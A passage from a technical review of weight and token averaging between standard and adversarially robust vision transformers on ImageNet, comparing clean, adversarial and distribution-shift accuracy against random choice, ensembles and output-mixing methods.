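Choosing between the two modes at random matches the equal soup's 81.49% clean accuracy when p = 0.588, but gives 21.5% adversarial accuracy, compared with the soup's 33.01%. The formula assumes that the attacker knows which mode will classify the image. Random choice could do better against an attacker who doesn't know, because the same perturbation would have to fool both modes.

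The soups lie above the chord at every measured β from 0.1 to 0.5, by as much as 14 points at β = 0.4. From β = 0.6 to 0.9 they fall below it, by 4.6 points at β = 0.7. For clean accuracy above about 82.4%, randomly switching between the two modes would therefore keep more robustness than averaging their tokens.

The trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy is also uneven. Moving β from 0 to 0.3 raises clean accuracy by 1.5 points and lowers adversarial accuracy by 3.3, while moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 raises clean accuracy by 1.9 points and lowers adversarial accuracy by 33.3. Setting β to 0.5 doesn't give half the robust model's robustness, and between 0.4 and 0.6 a user would need steps much finer than 0.1 to control the balance.

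Rebuffi and colleagues also tried combinations in which the shares of the tokens don't add up to 1. Both accuracies changed mainly along the line of the soups, so varying the total size of the token gave little additional control. They rescaled the two accuracies to the same range and ranked the combinations by their mean. The best combinations had a larger share of the robust token, which agrees with the peak above the chord at β = 0.4. They measured adversarial accuracy with only two PGD steps, so the results are approximate.

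After averaging, a soup is an ordinary ViT-B/16 with one classification token for all images, so co-training without separate tokens could in principle have produced the same weights. That co-training reached 82.37% clean accuracy and 0% adversarial accuracy, while the soup at β = 0.6 has 82.38% clean accuracy and 11.65% adversarial accuracy. The architecture can therefore represent a classifier that is as accurate on clean images and somewhat more robust, so the collapse to 0% was a failure of training.

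The full set of measurements covers only one trained network. With 50,000 test images, sampling error is far too small to explain a 14-point gap above the chord, but the shape of the curve might vary between training runs. It might also vary with α, and the published values along β are for α = 0.4. At α = 0.1 the robust mode keeps almost all the robustness of pure adversarial training, so soups made with it could be a better choice for someone who cares mainly about attacks.

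### Averaging all the weights

Croce and colleagues averaged all the weights of their robust ViT-B/16 with those of its standard copies, which they had fine-tuned at a tenth of the original learning rate. They published the trade-off only as a plot, so the values here are approximate readings from its axes. Clean accuracy rises from about 77% to 81% as adversarial accuracy falls from just under 60% to roughly 10%. These readings are too imprecise to show how far the soups rise above the chord, or whether they fall below it near the standard end as the token soups do.

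Longer fine-tuning moved the whole curve outward, so soups with the same adversarial accuracy had higher clean accuracy. The plot covers only up to three epochs of fine-tuning. Croce and colleagues used their 100-epoch copy only to study natural shifts, so the effect of much longer fine-tuning on the trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy remains unmeasured.

Weight averaging suits a user who already has a robust model, because making a standard copy takes only three epochs of ordinary training, compared with the 300 epochs that the robust model needed. The robust end is the original model, so it keeps its full adversarial accuracy. Dual tokens require a new 300-epoch training run on clean and attacked images, and at α = 0.4 the robust mode is 4 points less robust than a model trained only on attacks. But the clean end reaches 83.76% accuracy, and changing β means recalculating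 768 numbers instead of 86 million, so a system could use a different β for every image with almost no extra computation.

Croce and colleagues also measured how often their CIFAR-10 soups of an ℓ∞-robust model and its ℓ2 and ℓ1 copies resist all three attacks on the same image. The best soup, which contained only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 models, did so on 42.0% of images. Some soups resisted an attack better than the model trained against it. For example, the best defence against ℓ∞ attacks was a mixture of 90% of the ℓ∞ model and 10% of its ℓ2 copy. This comparison slightly favours the soup, because the ℓ2 copy had received 10 more epochs of adversarial training than the ℓ∞ model. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ model also improved when they gave it a share above 1 and its ℓ2 copy a negative share. However, the plotted adversarial accuracies there range only from 57.3% to 57.8%, so the gain is at most about half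 a point, or 25 of the 5,000 test images.

### Extrapolating past the two modes

Rebuffi and colleagues tested whether setting β slightly below 0 or above 1 would improve on the two modes. At β = 1.05, clean accuracy was 83.81%, compared with 83.76% in the clean mode. At β = −0.05, adversarial accuracy was 52.26%, compared with 52.19% in the robust mode. These gains correspond to about 25 and 35 more correctly classified images out of the 50,000 in the validation set.

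Differences this small can easily arise by chance. Suppose two equally accurate models each correctly label 300 images that the other gets wrong. In a fresh sample of the same size, their scores would typically differ by about 25 images by chance alone. Chance also plays a role in the choice of β if the experimenter tries several values and reports the best. Rebuffi and colleagues present the result only as an anecdote.

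The measurements show that accuracy doesn't drop suddenly just beyond either mode, but they don't establish that extrapolation improves clean or adversarial accuracy on ImageNet. The half-point gain from the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 models is too small to be conclusive.

### How strong the attacks were

All the adversarial accuracies along β come from the 40-step PGD attack. Rebuffi and colleagues used a stronger test only on the robust modes of networks trained with α between 0 and 0.4. It combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, an attack that tries to push the image towards particular wrong labels one after another:

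| α | 40-step PGD | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (adversarial training only) | 56.19% | 54.15% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 56.09% | 53.98% | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 55.46% | 53.24% | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 53.73% | 51.37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 52.19% | 49.55% | 2.6 |

PGD overestimates robustness slightly more as the weight of the clean loss increases. It follows the gradient of the loss, so it can miss a successful perturbation when a network's gradients are misleading. The overestimate could be larger still for the soups, because the averaged weights at each β were not adversarially trained themselves.

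The curve would probably stay above the chord under stronger attacks. These attacks lower the robust model's adversarial accuracy to 49.55%, which would lower the chord to 29.3% at the clean accuracy of the β = 0.4 soup. The soup's adversarial accuracy would have to fall by more than 15 points to reach the chord, about six times the drop in the robust model. The exact height of the curve is less certain, and the soup's 44.91% should be treated as an upper limit.

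Croce and colleagues tested their ImageNet soups with 40 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They used 5,000 images, so an adversarial accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. For the CIFAR-10 soups of three models, they also ran a stronger attack, with 100 steps and five random restarts, but on only 1,000 images. They did not run a similarly strengthened attack on the ImageNet soups of a standard and a robust model.

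These figures are for models from 2022 and 2023, and the best robust models have since improved. The 54.15% adversarial accuracy from pure adversarial training was a record in 2022, 6.55 points above the 47.60% that Debenedetti and colleagues had reported earlier that year. The usual reference is now RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and takes lower results from other attacks into account. RobustBench lists 58.50% for one CIFAR-10 model, measured with the same combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. The highest figure for ImageNet is 62.12% under AutoAttack, for the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison. That is about 8 points above the 2022 record, so soups made from a current robust model could start from a higher adversarial accuracy than the ones measured here.

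## Accuracy on natural shifts between the two models

Moving the mixing weight from the robust end to the standard end always lowers adversarial accuracy, but its effect on accuracy on naturally shifted images depends on the kind of shift. Rebuffi and colleagues tested the same token soups, from the network trained with α = 0.4, on all eight ImageNet variants. Accuracy was highest at β = 1 on four variants, at β = 0 on one, and at intermediate values on the other three.

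### Token soups on the ImageNet variants

The last column gives the best of the 11 values of β that they measured, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1:

| Test set | β = 0 (robust mode) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 (clean mode) | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.25% | 81.49% | 83.54% | 83.69% | 83.76% | 1 |
| ReaL | 84.73% | 87.18% | 88.46% | 88.50% | 88.52% | 1 |
| V2 | 66.04% | 70.21% | 72.94% | 73.48% | 73.53% | 1 |
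| A | 13.39% | 23.56% | 36.79% | 38.23% | 38.37% | 1 |
| R | 55.23% | 55.64% | 55.07% | 54.74% | 54.43% | 0.5 |
| Sketch | 39.62% | 40.70% | 41.22% | 41.17% | 41.15% | 0.8 |
| Conflict Stimuli | 56.48% | 49.14% | 41.64% | 40.00% | 39.77% | 0 |
| C | 56.67% | 64.74% | 69.97% | 70.07% | 69.92% | 0.9 |
| Mean | 56.30% | 59.08% | 61.20% | 61.23% | 61.18% | 0.9 |

On ImageNet, ReaL, V2 and A, all unaltered photographs, accuracy rises with every step towards the standard model. The rise is largest on ImageNet-A, at 25 points, 17 of them between β = 0.4 and β = 0.8. Over that range, adversarial accuracy falls from 44.91% to 0.34%. Recovering most of the lost accuracy on ImageNet-A therefore means giving up nearly all the protection against attacks.

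Conflict Stimuli shows the opposite trend. Accuracy falls at every step from the robust mode to the clean mode, by 16.7 points in total.

The best intermediate soup beats the better of the two modes by only 0.41 points on ImageNet-R, 0.15 on ImageNet-C and 0.07 on Sketch. The lead on Sketch is about 35 of roughly 50,000 images, which could easily be chance, especially as it is the best of 11 attempts. The leads on R and C could be real, but a user would barely notice them. It matters more that accuracy on R and Sketch hardly depends on β, varying by 1.2 points on R and 1.6 on Sketch across the whole range.

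This flatness is partly a result of co-training. A separately trained standard model was less accurate than a robust one by 7.8 points on R and 5.7 points on Sketch. In the co-trained network, the clean mode is only 0.8 points behind the robust mode on R and is 1.5 points ahead on Sketch. The two modes share almost all their weights, so the clean mode also benefits from training on attacked images. Soups of a standard and a robust model that share fewer weights could behave differently on R and Sketch.

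Averaging the tokens also does little to ease the conflict between ImageNet-A and Conflict Stimuli, the two sets that respond most strongly in opposite directions. If a user again picks the clean mode at random with probability p, the expected accuracies are

$$\text{A}=13.39+24.98\,p,\qquad \text{Conflict Stimuli}=56.48-16.71\,p$$

The soup at β = 0.7 has 44.38% accuracy on Conflict Stimuli and 33.72% on ImageNet-A. Random choice between the two models gives the same accuracy on Conflict Stimuli when p = 0.724, but 31.5% on ImageNet-A, about 2 points less than the soup. At β = 0.4, the soup is about 2 points worse than random choice. No measured soup differs from random choice by more than this, whereas in the trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy, soups beat random choice by up to 14 points. Conflict Stimuli has only 1,280 images, so a 2-point difference is also close to the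 sampling error.

The highest mean accuracy over the eight sets, 61.23% at β = 0.9, is only 0.05 points above the clean mode's. A separately trained standard model has a mean of 55.84%, so almost all the improvement over it comes from co-training rather than averaging. The soup at β = 0.9 also has only 0.06% adversarial accuracy. At β = 0.5, adversarial accuracy is 33.01% and the mean over the eight sets is 59.08%, about 2 points below the best.

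### Searching over combinations of four models

Croce and colleagues looked for soups suited to particular shifts. They combined four ViT-B/16 networks: the ℓ∞-robust original, copies of it fine-tuned to resist ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and the standard copy they had fine-tuned for 100 epochs. Each network's share ranged from −0.4 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2, and the four shares had to sum to 1.

They give the number of soups as 460, but the grid they describe contains 480. If each share is written as −0.4 + 0.2u, with u a whole number from 0 to 9, the four values of u must add up to 13. The number of ways to do this is

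$$\binom{16}{3}-4\binom{6}{3}=560-80=480$$

The difference has no bearing on the results.

They scored every soup on 1,000 randomly chosen labelled images from each test set, except Conflict Stimuli, where they used all 1,280. For ImageNet-C they combined the scores for all corruptions and severities. They then selected soups in two ways. The "single soup" had the highest mean score over the eight sets, while the "dataset-specific" soups were the best on each set separately. The table gives their accuracy on the complete test sets, together with the model that dominated the five best soups for each set:

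| Test set | Single soup | Dataset-specific soup | Difference (points) | Dominant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.49% | 82.29% | −0.2 | Standard |
| ReaL | 87.85% | 87.89% | 0.0 | Standard |
| V2 | 71.99% | 71.95% | 0.0 | Standard |
| A | 34.31% | 38.27% | +4.0 | Standard |
| R | 53.84% | 56.39% | +2.6 | ℓ∞-robust |
| Sketch | 39.84% | 40.73% | +0.9 | ℓ∞-robust |
| Conflict Stimuli | 38.52% | 67.03% | +28.5 | ℓ∞-robust |
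| C | 66.82% | 69.34% | +2.5 | Standard |
| Mean | 59.46% | 64.24% | +4.8 | |

The mean accuracy of 64.24% combines the scores of a different soup for each set, so no single network has that accuracy. Choosing the soup this way requires knowing which kind of shift to expect. About three quarters of the gain over the single soup comes from Conflict Stimuli. On the other seven sets, the gain averages 1.4 points.

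The result on Conflict Stimuli is somewhat optimistic because the search for the best soup used the same 1,280 images on which Croce and colleagues report the final accuracy. Still, the best soup is 7.6 points more accurate than the ℓ∞-robust original, which scored 59.45%. On R and Sketch, the dataset-specific soups beat the original by only 0.6 points each.

On ImageNet-A, the dataset-specific soup is 10 points more accurate than a separately trained standard model. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the soup's standard ingredient began as a robust model. Croce and colleagues plot that ingredient's accuracy on the images used to choose the soups, but don't report it for the full test set. On the images used to choose them, the best soups beat all four of their ingredients on every set except ImageNet. That comparison favours the soups, because each had the highest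 score on those images among hundreds of candidates.

Many soups were almost equally good. The runner-up to the single soup averaged 59.48% on the full test sets, 0.02 points more than the single soup itself. It was 3.3 points worse on ImageNet-A, but 1.9 points better on ImageNet-C and 2.7 points better on Conflict Stimuli. A search on 1,000 images can't reliably separate such close candidates, because the standard error on that many images is 1.2 points for a soup with 82% accuracy. This also explains how the soup chosen specifically for ImageNet could be slightly less accurate than the single soup on the full ImageNet set.

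### What the chosen shares show

The standard model had a share of 0.8 or 1 in the best soups for ImageNet, ReaL, V2, A and C. Croce and colleagues expected this, because these sets are closest to the images that standard training uses. At least one robust model also contributed to each of these soups, even when the standard model's share was 1, because the shares of two robust models can cancel, for example at 0.2 and −0.2.

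The shares agree fairly well with the token soups. Both studies favour giving more weight to the standard model for photographs and corrupted photographs, and to the robust model for Conflict Stimuli. But as the best compromise across all eight sets, Croce and colleagues' single soup has similar shares of the standard and ℓ∞-robust models, whereas the best token soup has β = 0.9. This is probably because the clean mode of the co-trained network already does well on R and Sketch, so it needs little of the robust token. The mixing weights for one design therefore can't be reused for the other, even though both designs range from a standard model to a robust one.

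### Negative shares and texture

In all the best soups for Conflict Stimuli, the standard copy had a share of −0.4. Because the shares sum to 1, we can rewrite any of these soups as the ℓ∞-robust original plus a set of changes:

$$\theta=\theta_{\infty}+s\,(\theta_{\text{standard}}-\theta_{\infty})+a\,(\theta_{2}-\theta_{\infty})+b\,(\theta_{1}-\theta_{\infty})$$

Here s, a and b are the shares of the standard, ℓ2-robust and ℓ1-robust copies, and the original has the remaining share, 1 − s − a − b. Each bracket is a task vector, the change that one round of fine-tuning made to the original's weights. A share of s = −0.4 subtracts 0.4 times the change made by 100 epochs of standard training.

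Croce and colleagues suggest that this reduces the texture bias of standard models and strengthens the attention to shape that adversarial training has already produced. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) calls a network texture-biased if it classifies images by texture rather than shape when the two conflict. Only the shape label counts as correct on Conflict Stimuli, so a network that relies less on texture should score higher.

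*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* makes the explanation plausible. It showed that training on images with colour distortion, noise and blur substantially reduces texture bias, while training on random crops increases it. The bias therefore depends on how the training images look, and adversarial training, like noise and blur, disturbs their fine detail.

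*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a more direct test of whether texture bias can be reduced in an existing network. The experiment kept the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and retrained only the last layer, which combines the features into a prediction, on images with altered textures. The resulting network preferred shape about as strongly as one trained from scratch on both ordinary and altered images. A standard network can therefore represent shape well and still base its decisions on texture. Changing how much each feature counts can correct this, and interpolating between the weights of the two models might have a similar effect.

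Accuracy alone can't confirm that this happened. A network can label a conflict image by its shape, by its texture or as something unrelated. If a negative share mainly turned unrelated answers into correct ones, accuracy would rise without any decrease in texture answers. Counting the texture answers at s = 0 and s = −0.4 would show whether they decreased, but Croce and colleagues report only accuracy. Standard training also changes more than a network's use of texture, so reversing its effects could help for other reasons.

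The search went no lower than −0.4, so an even more negative share might work better on Conflict Stimuli. It would probably reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the best soups have a large positive share of the standard copy. Croce and colleagues don't report a share of −0.4 for R or Sketch. A preference for texture may reduce accuracy less on sketches, which have little texture to mislead a network.

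### Corruption type and severity

Croce and colleagues searched for the best soup for each type and severity of corruption in ImageNet-C, and found that the best shares depend on both. As pixelation became more severe, the standard model's share decreased and the ℓ1-robust model's share increased. As JPEG compression became more severe, the standard model's share also decreased, but the ℓ∞-robust model's share increased instead.

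The geometry of the attacks may explain the difference. An ℓ1 attacker can change a few pixels a lot, whereas an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel a little. Pixelation replaces small blocks with a single colour, so its largest changes are along edges and in fine patterns. Moderate JPEG compression spreads smaller errors over much of the image. Croce and colleagues suggest that different corruptions may resemble attacks in different norms, but they don't measure this.

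Adversarial training shouldn't help equally against all corruptions. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, studied why it helps against noise and many kinds of blur but lowers accuracy under fog and reduced contrast. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

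Yin and colleagues explain this using the Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness across the image, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Noise adds a relatively large amount of high-frequency content, and blur removes it. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. Yin and colleagues proposed that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely more on the coarse patterns that fog and contrast changes disturb.

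To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same ℓ2 norm, and measured the errors of a standard and an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies and less robust at the very lowest ones. When they added noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Like adversarial training, filtering out high frequencies before classification improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast.

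But frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on noise with the same average frequency content as fog. This made it more robust to low-frequency patterns but less accurate on foggy images. In the heaviest fog, it was 46.26% accurate, compared with 74.29% for a standard network. Fog evidently has some structure that random noise with the same frequencies lacks.

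If the explanation also holds for vision transformers on ImageNet, the standard copy should keep a large share of the soup under fog and low contrast even at high severity, unlike under pixelation and JPEG compression. Choosing one soup for all of ImageNet-C then means compromising between corruptions that favour different models. Croce and colleagues expect a separate soup for each corruption and severity to raise accuracy further. They show the composition of these soups but not their accuracy, so the size of the gain is unknown.

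### The strength and type of the training attack

Kireev and colleagues' finding that the strength of the attacks matters for corruptions raises the question of whether weaker attacks would make better ingredients. Croce and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the ℓ∞-robust original for one epoch against attacks with half or a quarter of the usual limits. The usual limits were 4/255 for ℓ∞, 4 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1. They combined each set of three robust models with the same standard copy and repeated the search. The dataset-specific soups had these accuracies:

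| Test set | Usual limits | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.29% | 81.85% | 82.68% |
| ReaL | 87.89% | 87.47% | 87.72% |
| V2 | 71.95% | 72.34% | 72.21% |
| A | 38.27% | 36.25% | 35.61% |
| R | 56.39% | 53.80% | 54.00% |
| Sketch | 40.73% | 39.32% | 39.79% |
| Conflict Stimuli | 67.03% | 62.19% | 59.22% |
| C | 69.34% | 69.44% | 69.49% |
| Mean | 64.24% | 62.83% | 62.59% |

Weaker attacks gave clearly worse soups for Conflict Stimuli and R, where the robust model matters most, and improved accuracy on V2 and C by at most 0.4 points. The single soup's mean accuracy fell only from 59.46% to 59.10% at half the usual attack limits and to 59.01% at a quarter. The limit therefore matters little for a soup meant as a general compromise, but a great deal for one specialised in shape.

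The comparison may understate the effect of attack strength. All the weaker versions started from a model trained for 300 epochs to be robust at 4/255, and one more epoch may not have changed it completely. Croce and colleagues suggest including models with several limits for the same norm in the soup. The search could then set the strength for each shift.

Rebuffi and colleagues varied the attack in co-training instead. With α = 0.5, they compared their usual ℓ∞ attack with ℓ2 attacks at limits from 1 to 8, with ℓ∞ attacks that push each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and with Pyramid, an attack that others had designed for training vision transformers. For each type, they report the soup with the best mean over the eight variants:

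| Attack during co-training | A | R | Sketch | Conflict Stimuli | C | Mean of all eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, any wrong class | 34.81% | 54.15% | 40.37% | 41.25% | 69.54% | 60.56% |
| ℓ2, any wrong class | 35.17% | 52.59% | 39.34% | 38.75% | 68.99% | 59.89% |
| ℓ∞, random target class | 33.87% | 52.90% | 38.70% | 39.06% | 68.49% | 59.64% |
| Pyramid | 35.15% | 53.94% | 39.40% | 41.88% | 68.39% | 60.49% |

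The means differ by less than a point, and the best attack varies from set to set. With the usual attack, changing α from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the best mean by 0.67 points, about as much as most differences between attacks. All four co-trained networks scored far higher than the standard model, so training on attacked images mattered much more than the kind of attack. Each setting was trained only once, so the 0.07-point gap between the usual attack and Pyramid doesn't show which is better.

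### How many labelled images the search needs

Choosing a soup for a new shift requires labelled examples of it, but not many. For each of ImageNet, ImageNet-A, Sketch and Conflict Stimuli, Croce and colleagues set aside 500 of their search images as a test set and drew between 10 and 500 of the rest. They picked the soup that was most accurate on the drawn images, measured its accuracy on the test set, and repeated this 50 times for each number of images. With more than 100 images, the chosen soup had high test accuracy that varied little between draws.

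One hundred images can be enough for the search because all four ingredients already recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The search only sets their four shares, which sum to 1, so it has three numbers to choose. Training a classifier from scratch would take far more images, since 100 cover at most a tenth of the classes. The search also doesn't need exact scores, because choosing the slightly worse of two similar soups loses little accuracy. At 40% accuracy, a score based on 100 images has a standard error of almost 5 points, but all candidates are scored on the same images, so much of that error affects them equally.

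Even a very small sample of images may be useful for choosing a soup. In the plots by Croce and colleagues, which include results for samples of 10 images, the accuracy axes span only about 6 points for Sketch and Conflict Stimuli, 8 for ImageNet and 13 for ImageNet-A. The axis for Conflict Stimuli starts at about 62%, above the ℓ∞-robust original's 59.45% on the full set. These soups were tested on images not used to choose them, so the gain on Conflict Stimuli isn't just due to selecting and testing on the same data.

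The results vary across the 50 trials only because each search used a different sample of images from the same pool. All trials used the same four networks, so they don't show whether newly trained networks would give equally good soups.

Croce and colleagues left open whether one could choose the mixing weights without labels. *DaWin* (2024) explores this for models without adversarial training. It averages a zero-shot CLIP model with its fine-tuned version, using a different mixing weight for each image. In a search that used the correct labels, the best weight varied widely between images on ImageNet and five shifted sets, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.28 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting the weight per image might therefore help, because even the best fixed weight for a whole test set is wrong for many of its images.

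*Self-Soupervision* (2026) uses unlabelled images to improve the models being averaged, rather than to choose each model's share of the average. It trains the models without labels on images from the shifted distribution, fine-tunes them on labelled ImageNet images and then averages them. This raised accuracy by 3.5 points on ImageNet-C and 7 points on LAION-C, another set of corrupted images, although the models were not trained on the test images themselves.

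Either approach could in principle include robust models. Setting β for each image takes little compute with token soups, but it would also give an attacker a new target. A perturbation that causes the selection method to treat an altered image as unaltered could push β towards the standard end, where the network has almost no robustness.

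## Whether averaged models beat the alternatives

Whether a soup is an improvement depends on what its user would otherwise run. That could be one of the two original models, a random choice between them for each image, an ensemble of their outputs, or a single model trained for the desired compromise. These options differ in cost:

| Option | Network passes per image | Training beyond the two original models |
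|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1 | None, if averaging works |
| One original model | 1 | None |
| Random choice (the chord) | 1 | None |
| Ensemble of outputs | 2 | None |
| Model trained for the compromise | 1 | A new run for each compromise |

A soup beats the original models if it is more accurate than both on the same test. Rebuffi and colleagues' token soups did this on only three of the eight ImageNet variants, by at most 0.41 points. A soup beats the other options if it is more accurate on one measure and no less accurate on any other.

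### Random choice between the two models

Rebuffi and colleagues made soups and ensembles from the same co-trained network and tested both on all eight variants. In an ensemble, β is the clean mode's share when averaging the two modes' class probabilities. The table compares both at β = 0.5 with picking either mode at random with equal probability:

| Test set | Random choice | Soup | Soup's lead (points) | Ensemble | Ensemble's lead (points) |
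|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.0% | 81.49% | +0.5 | 83.24% | +2.2 |
| ReaL | 86.6% | 87.18% | +0.6 | 88.39% | +1.8 |
| V2 | 69.8% | 70.21% | +0.4 | 72.88% | +3.1 |
| A | 25.9% | 23.56% | −2.3 | 32.13% | +6.3 |
| R | 54.8% | 55.64% | +0.8 | 56.65% | +1.8 |
| Sketch | 40.4% | 40.70% | +0.3 | 41.28% | +0.9 |
| Conflict Stimuli | 48.1% | 49.14% | +1.0 | 51.41% | +3.3 |
| C | 63.3% | 64.74% | +1.4 | 69.79% | +6.5 |
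| Mean | 58.7% | 59.08% | +0.3 | 61.97% | +3.2 |

The soup beats random choice on seven of the eight sets, but mostly by less than a percentage point. On ImageNet-A it is 2.3 points worse. Its lead on Conflict Stimuli is 13 images. Under adversarial attack, its accuracy is 33.01%, compared with 26.1% for random choice.

The soup has a deficit on ImageNet-A because accuracy changes at different rates on different test sets. At β = 0.5, the soup has closed 59% of the accuracy gap from the robust mode to the clean mode on ImageNet and 61% on ImageNet-C, but only 41% on ImageNet-A. Picking the clean mode with probability 0.41, and the robust mode otherwise, would match the soup on ImageNet-A. Compared with that random choice, the soup leads by 1.0 points on ImageNet, 2.7 on ImageNet-C and 2.1 under attack. It trails only on Conflict Stimuli, by 0.5 points, which is well within the sampling error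 for 1,280 images. Overall, the equal soup is therefore a small improvement on random choice.

### Averaging outputs instead of weights

The equal ensemble beats the equal soup on every set. A small share for the clean mode also helps an ensemble more than a soup. At β = 0.1, the ensemble is more accurate than the robust mode by 7.8 points on ImageNet-A and 7.5 points on ImageNet-C, and it loses 0.07 points on Conflict Stimuli. The soup at β = 0.1 gains 0.6 points on each of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C and loses 0.8 points on Conflict Stimuli.

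This is probably because an ensemble's prediction depends on how confident each mode is about each image. A confident clean mode with 10% of the weight can change the prediction when the robust mode gives two labels similar probabilities, but not when the robust mode strongly favors one label. A soup can't combine predictions this way because it produces only one set of probabilities.

In Rebuffi and colleagues' plots, ensembles also trade off clean and adversarial accuracy better than soups, although the researchers describe the soups as close behind. The two modes share almost all their weights, so the ensemble needs hardly any extra memory, but it still processes every image twice. A user who has enough compute for that could also consider a larger single network, which the study did not test.

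### How much of the gain comes from averaging

Rebuffi et al. and Croce et al. both used ViT-B/16 networks trained on ImageNet and the same eight test sets. Comparing their soups with three models trained by other methods shows how much averaging contributes. The Masked Autoencoder is trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images before it is fine-tuned on labels. Pyramid-AT is trained on clean images and images altered by the Pyramid attack, using the same weights for both. For AdvProp, Croce et al. used attacks that push each image towards a random wrong class.

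The last column leaves out Conflict Stimuli, the set on which accuracy varies most between models:

| Model | Passes per image | Mean of eight sets | Mean without Conflict Stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 55.84% | 59.46% |
| Adversarial training | 1 | 56.09% | 55.61% |
| Masked Autoencoder | 1 | 57.23% | 61.44% |
| Pyramid-AT | 1 | 58.86% | 61.94% |
| Ensemble of separate standard and robust models | 2 | 58.99% | 60.79% |
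| Single soup of four models | 1 | 59.46% | 62.45% |
| Ensemble of the same four models | 4 | 60.02% | 60.59% |
| AdvProp | 1 | 60.14% | 63.16% |
| Co-trained network, clean mode | 1 | 61.18% | 64.24% |
| Co-trained network, best soup (β = 0.9) | 1 | 61.23% | 64.27% |
| Co-trained network, best ensemble (β = 0.7) | 2 | 62.18% | 64.05% |

Nearly all of the best token soup's lead over the other models comes from co-training rather than averaging. The clean mode beats the Masked Autoencoder by 3.95 points without any averaging, which is almost the whole 4.00-point lead that Rebuffi and colleagues emphasise for their soup. They chose β = 0.9 using the same test sets on which they report the soup's accuracy, so even the remaining 0.05 points may be due to selection.

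The ensemble's advantage over the clean mode comes entirely from Conflict Stimuli. Without that set, the clean mode, the best soup and the best ensemble all score between 64.0% and 64.3%. Retuning the ensemble's β for the other seven sets would raise its mean only to 64.27%, the same as the soup's. Averaging weights or outputs can help with shifts like those in Conflict Stimuli, but neither meaningfully improves the mean over the other sets.

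Co-training also explains most of the lead over AdvProp and Pyramid-AT, which themselves train on both clean and attacked images. The choice of attack and the weight of the clean loss matter too. With AdvProp's kind of attack and equal weights for the two losses, the best token soup averaged 59.64%, below AdvProp's 60.14%. With the Pyramid attack, a soup from a two-token network reached 60.49%, 1.6 points more than Pyramid-AT with fully shared weights.

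Averaging's contribution to the single soup of Croce and colleagues is harder to determine. The soup's mean is 3.4 points higher than that of the robust original, one of its ingredients, but the accuracy of another ingredient, the standard copy, on the full test sets is unpublished. Averaging would have added little if the copy alone scored close to 59%, but it would account for most of the gain if the copy scored about 56%, like a standard model trained from scratch.

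In a related experiment, Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned standard and robust ImageNet models on five other datasets and found almost the same average accuracy, 87.35% for the standard starting model and 87.29% for the robust one. This is weak evidence that a robust starting point doesn't make a standard model better in general. But the test images were not shifted, so the standard copy could still have an advantage on sets such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

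The comparison with the four-model ensemble also depends on Conflict Stimuli. The ensemble leads the single soup by 0.6 points over all eight sets but trails by 1.9 points without Conflict Stimuli. The ensemble gives equal shares to its members, three of which are robust, so it resembles a robust model more than the single soup does. Croce and colleagues searched for the soup's shares but not for the ensemble's, which puts the ensemble at a disadvantage.

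### Mixing the outputs of unrelated models

Unlike weight averaging, output averaging works for any two classifiers with the same classes. Averaging the outputs of the separately trained standard and robust ViT-B/16 models, whose averaged weights were useless, gave a mean of 58.99%, nearly 3 points above either model. Later work has used output averaging to reduce the loss of clean accuracy in robust models.

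In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) mix the class probabilities of a standard and a robust model. A third network, adapted from a detector of attacked images, sets each model's share of the mix for each image. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, this system reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255.

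An attacker could also target the mixing network. Bai and colleagues trained it on attacks designed to fool the whole system, since a detector may fail against kinds of attack missing from its training. They report that another group found that their mixed classifier withstood attacks outside the training threat model better than its robust component did. These were still adversarial attacks, so the result doesn't show how the system performs on natural shifts.

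Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, dispense with the mixing network and use fixed shares. Their method relies on the observation that robust models are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose the standard model puts all its probability on one class, and β is its share of the mixture. Let m be the robust model's margin, the difference between its highest and second-highest class probabilities. The robust model's prediction is sure to win if

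$$(1-\beta)\,m>\beta,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad m>\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

When the standard model's share, β, is 0.2, the robust model needs a margin of more than 0.25 to override the standard model. At β = 0.5, it would need a margin of more than 1, which is impossible, so an attacker who fools the standard model succeeds. The standard model's share must therefore stay below one half.

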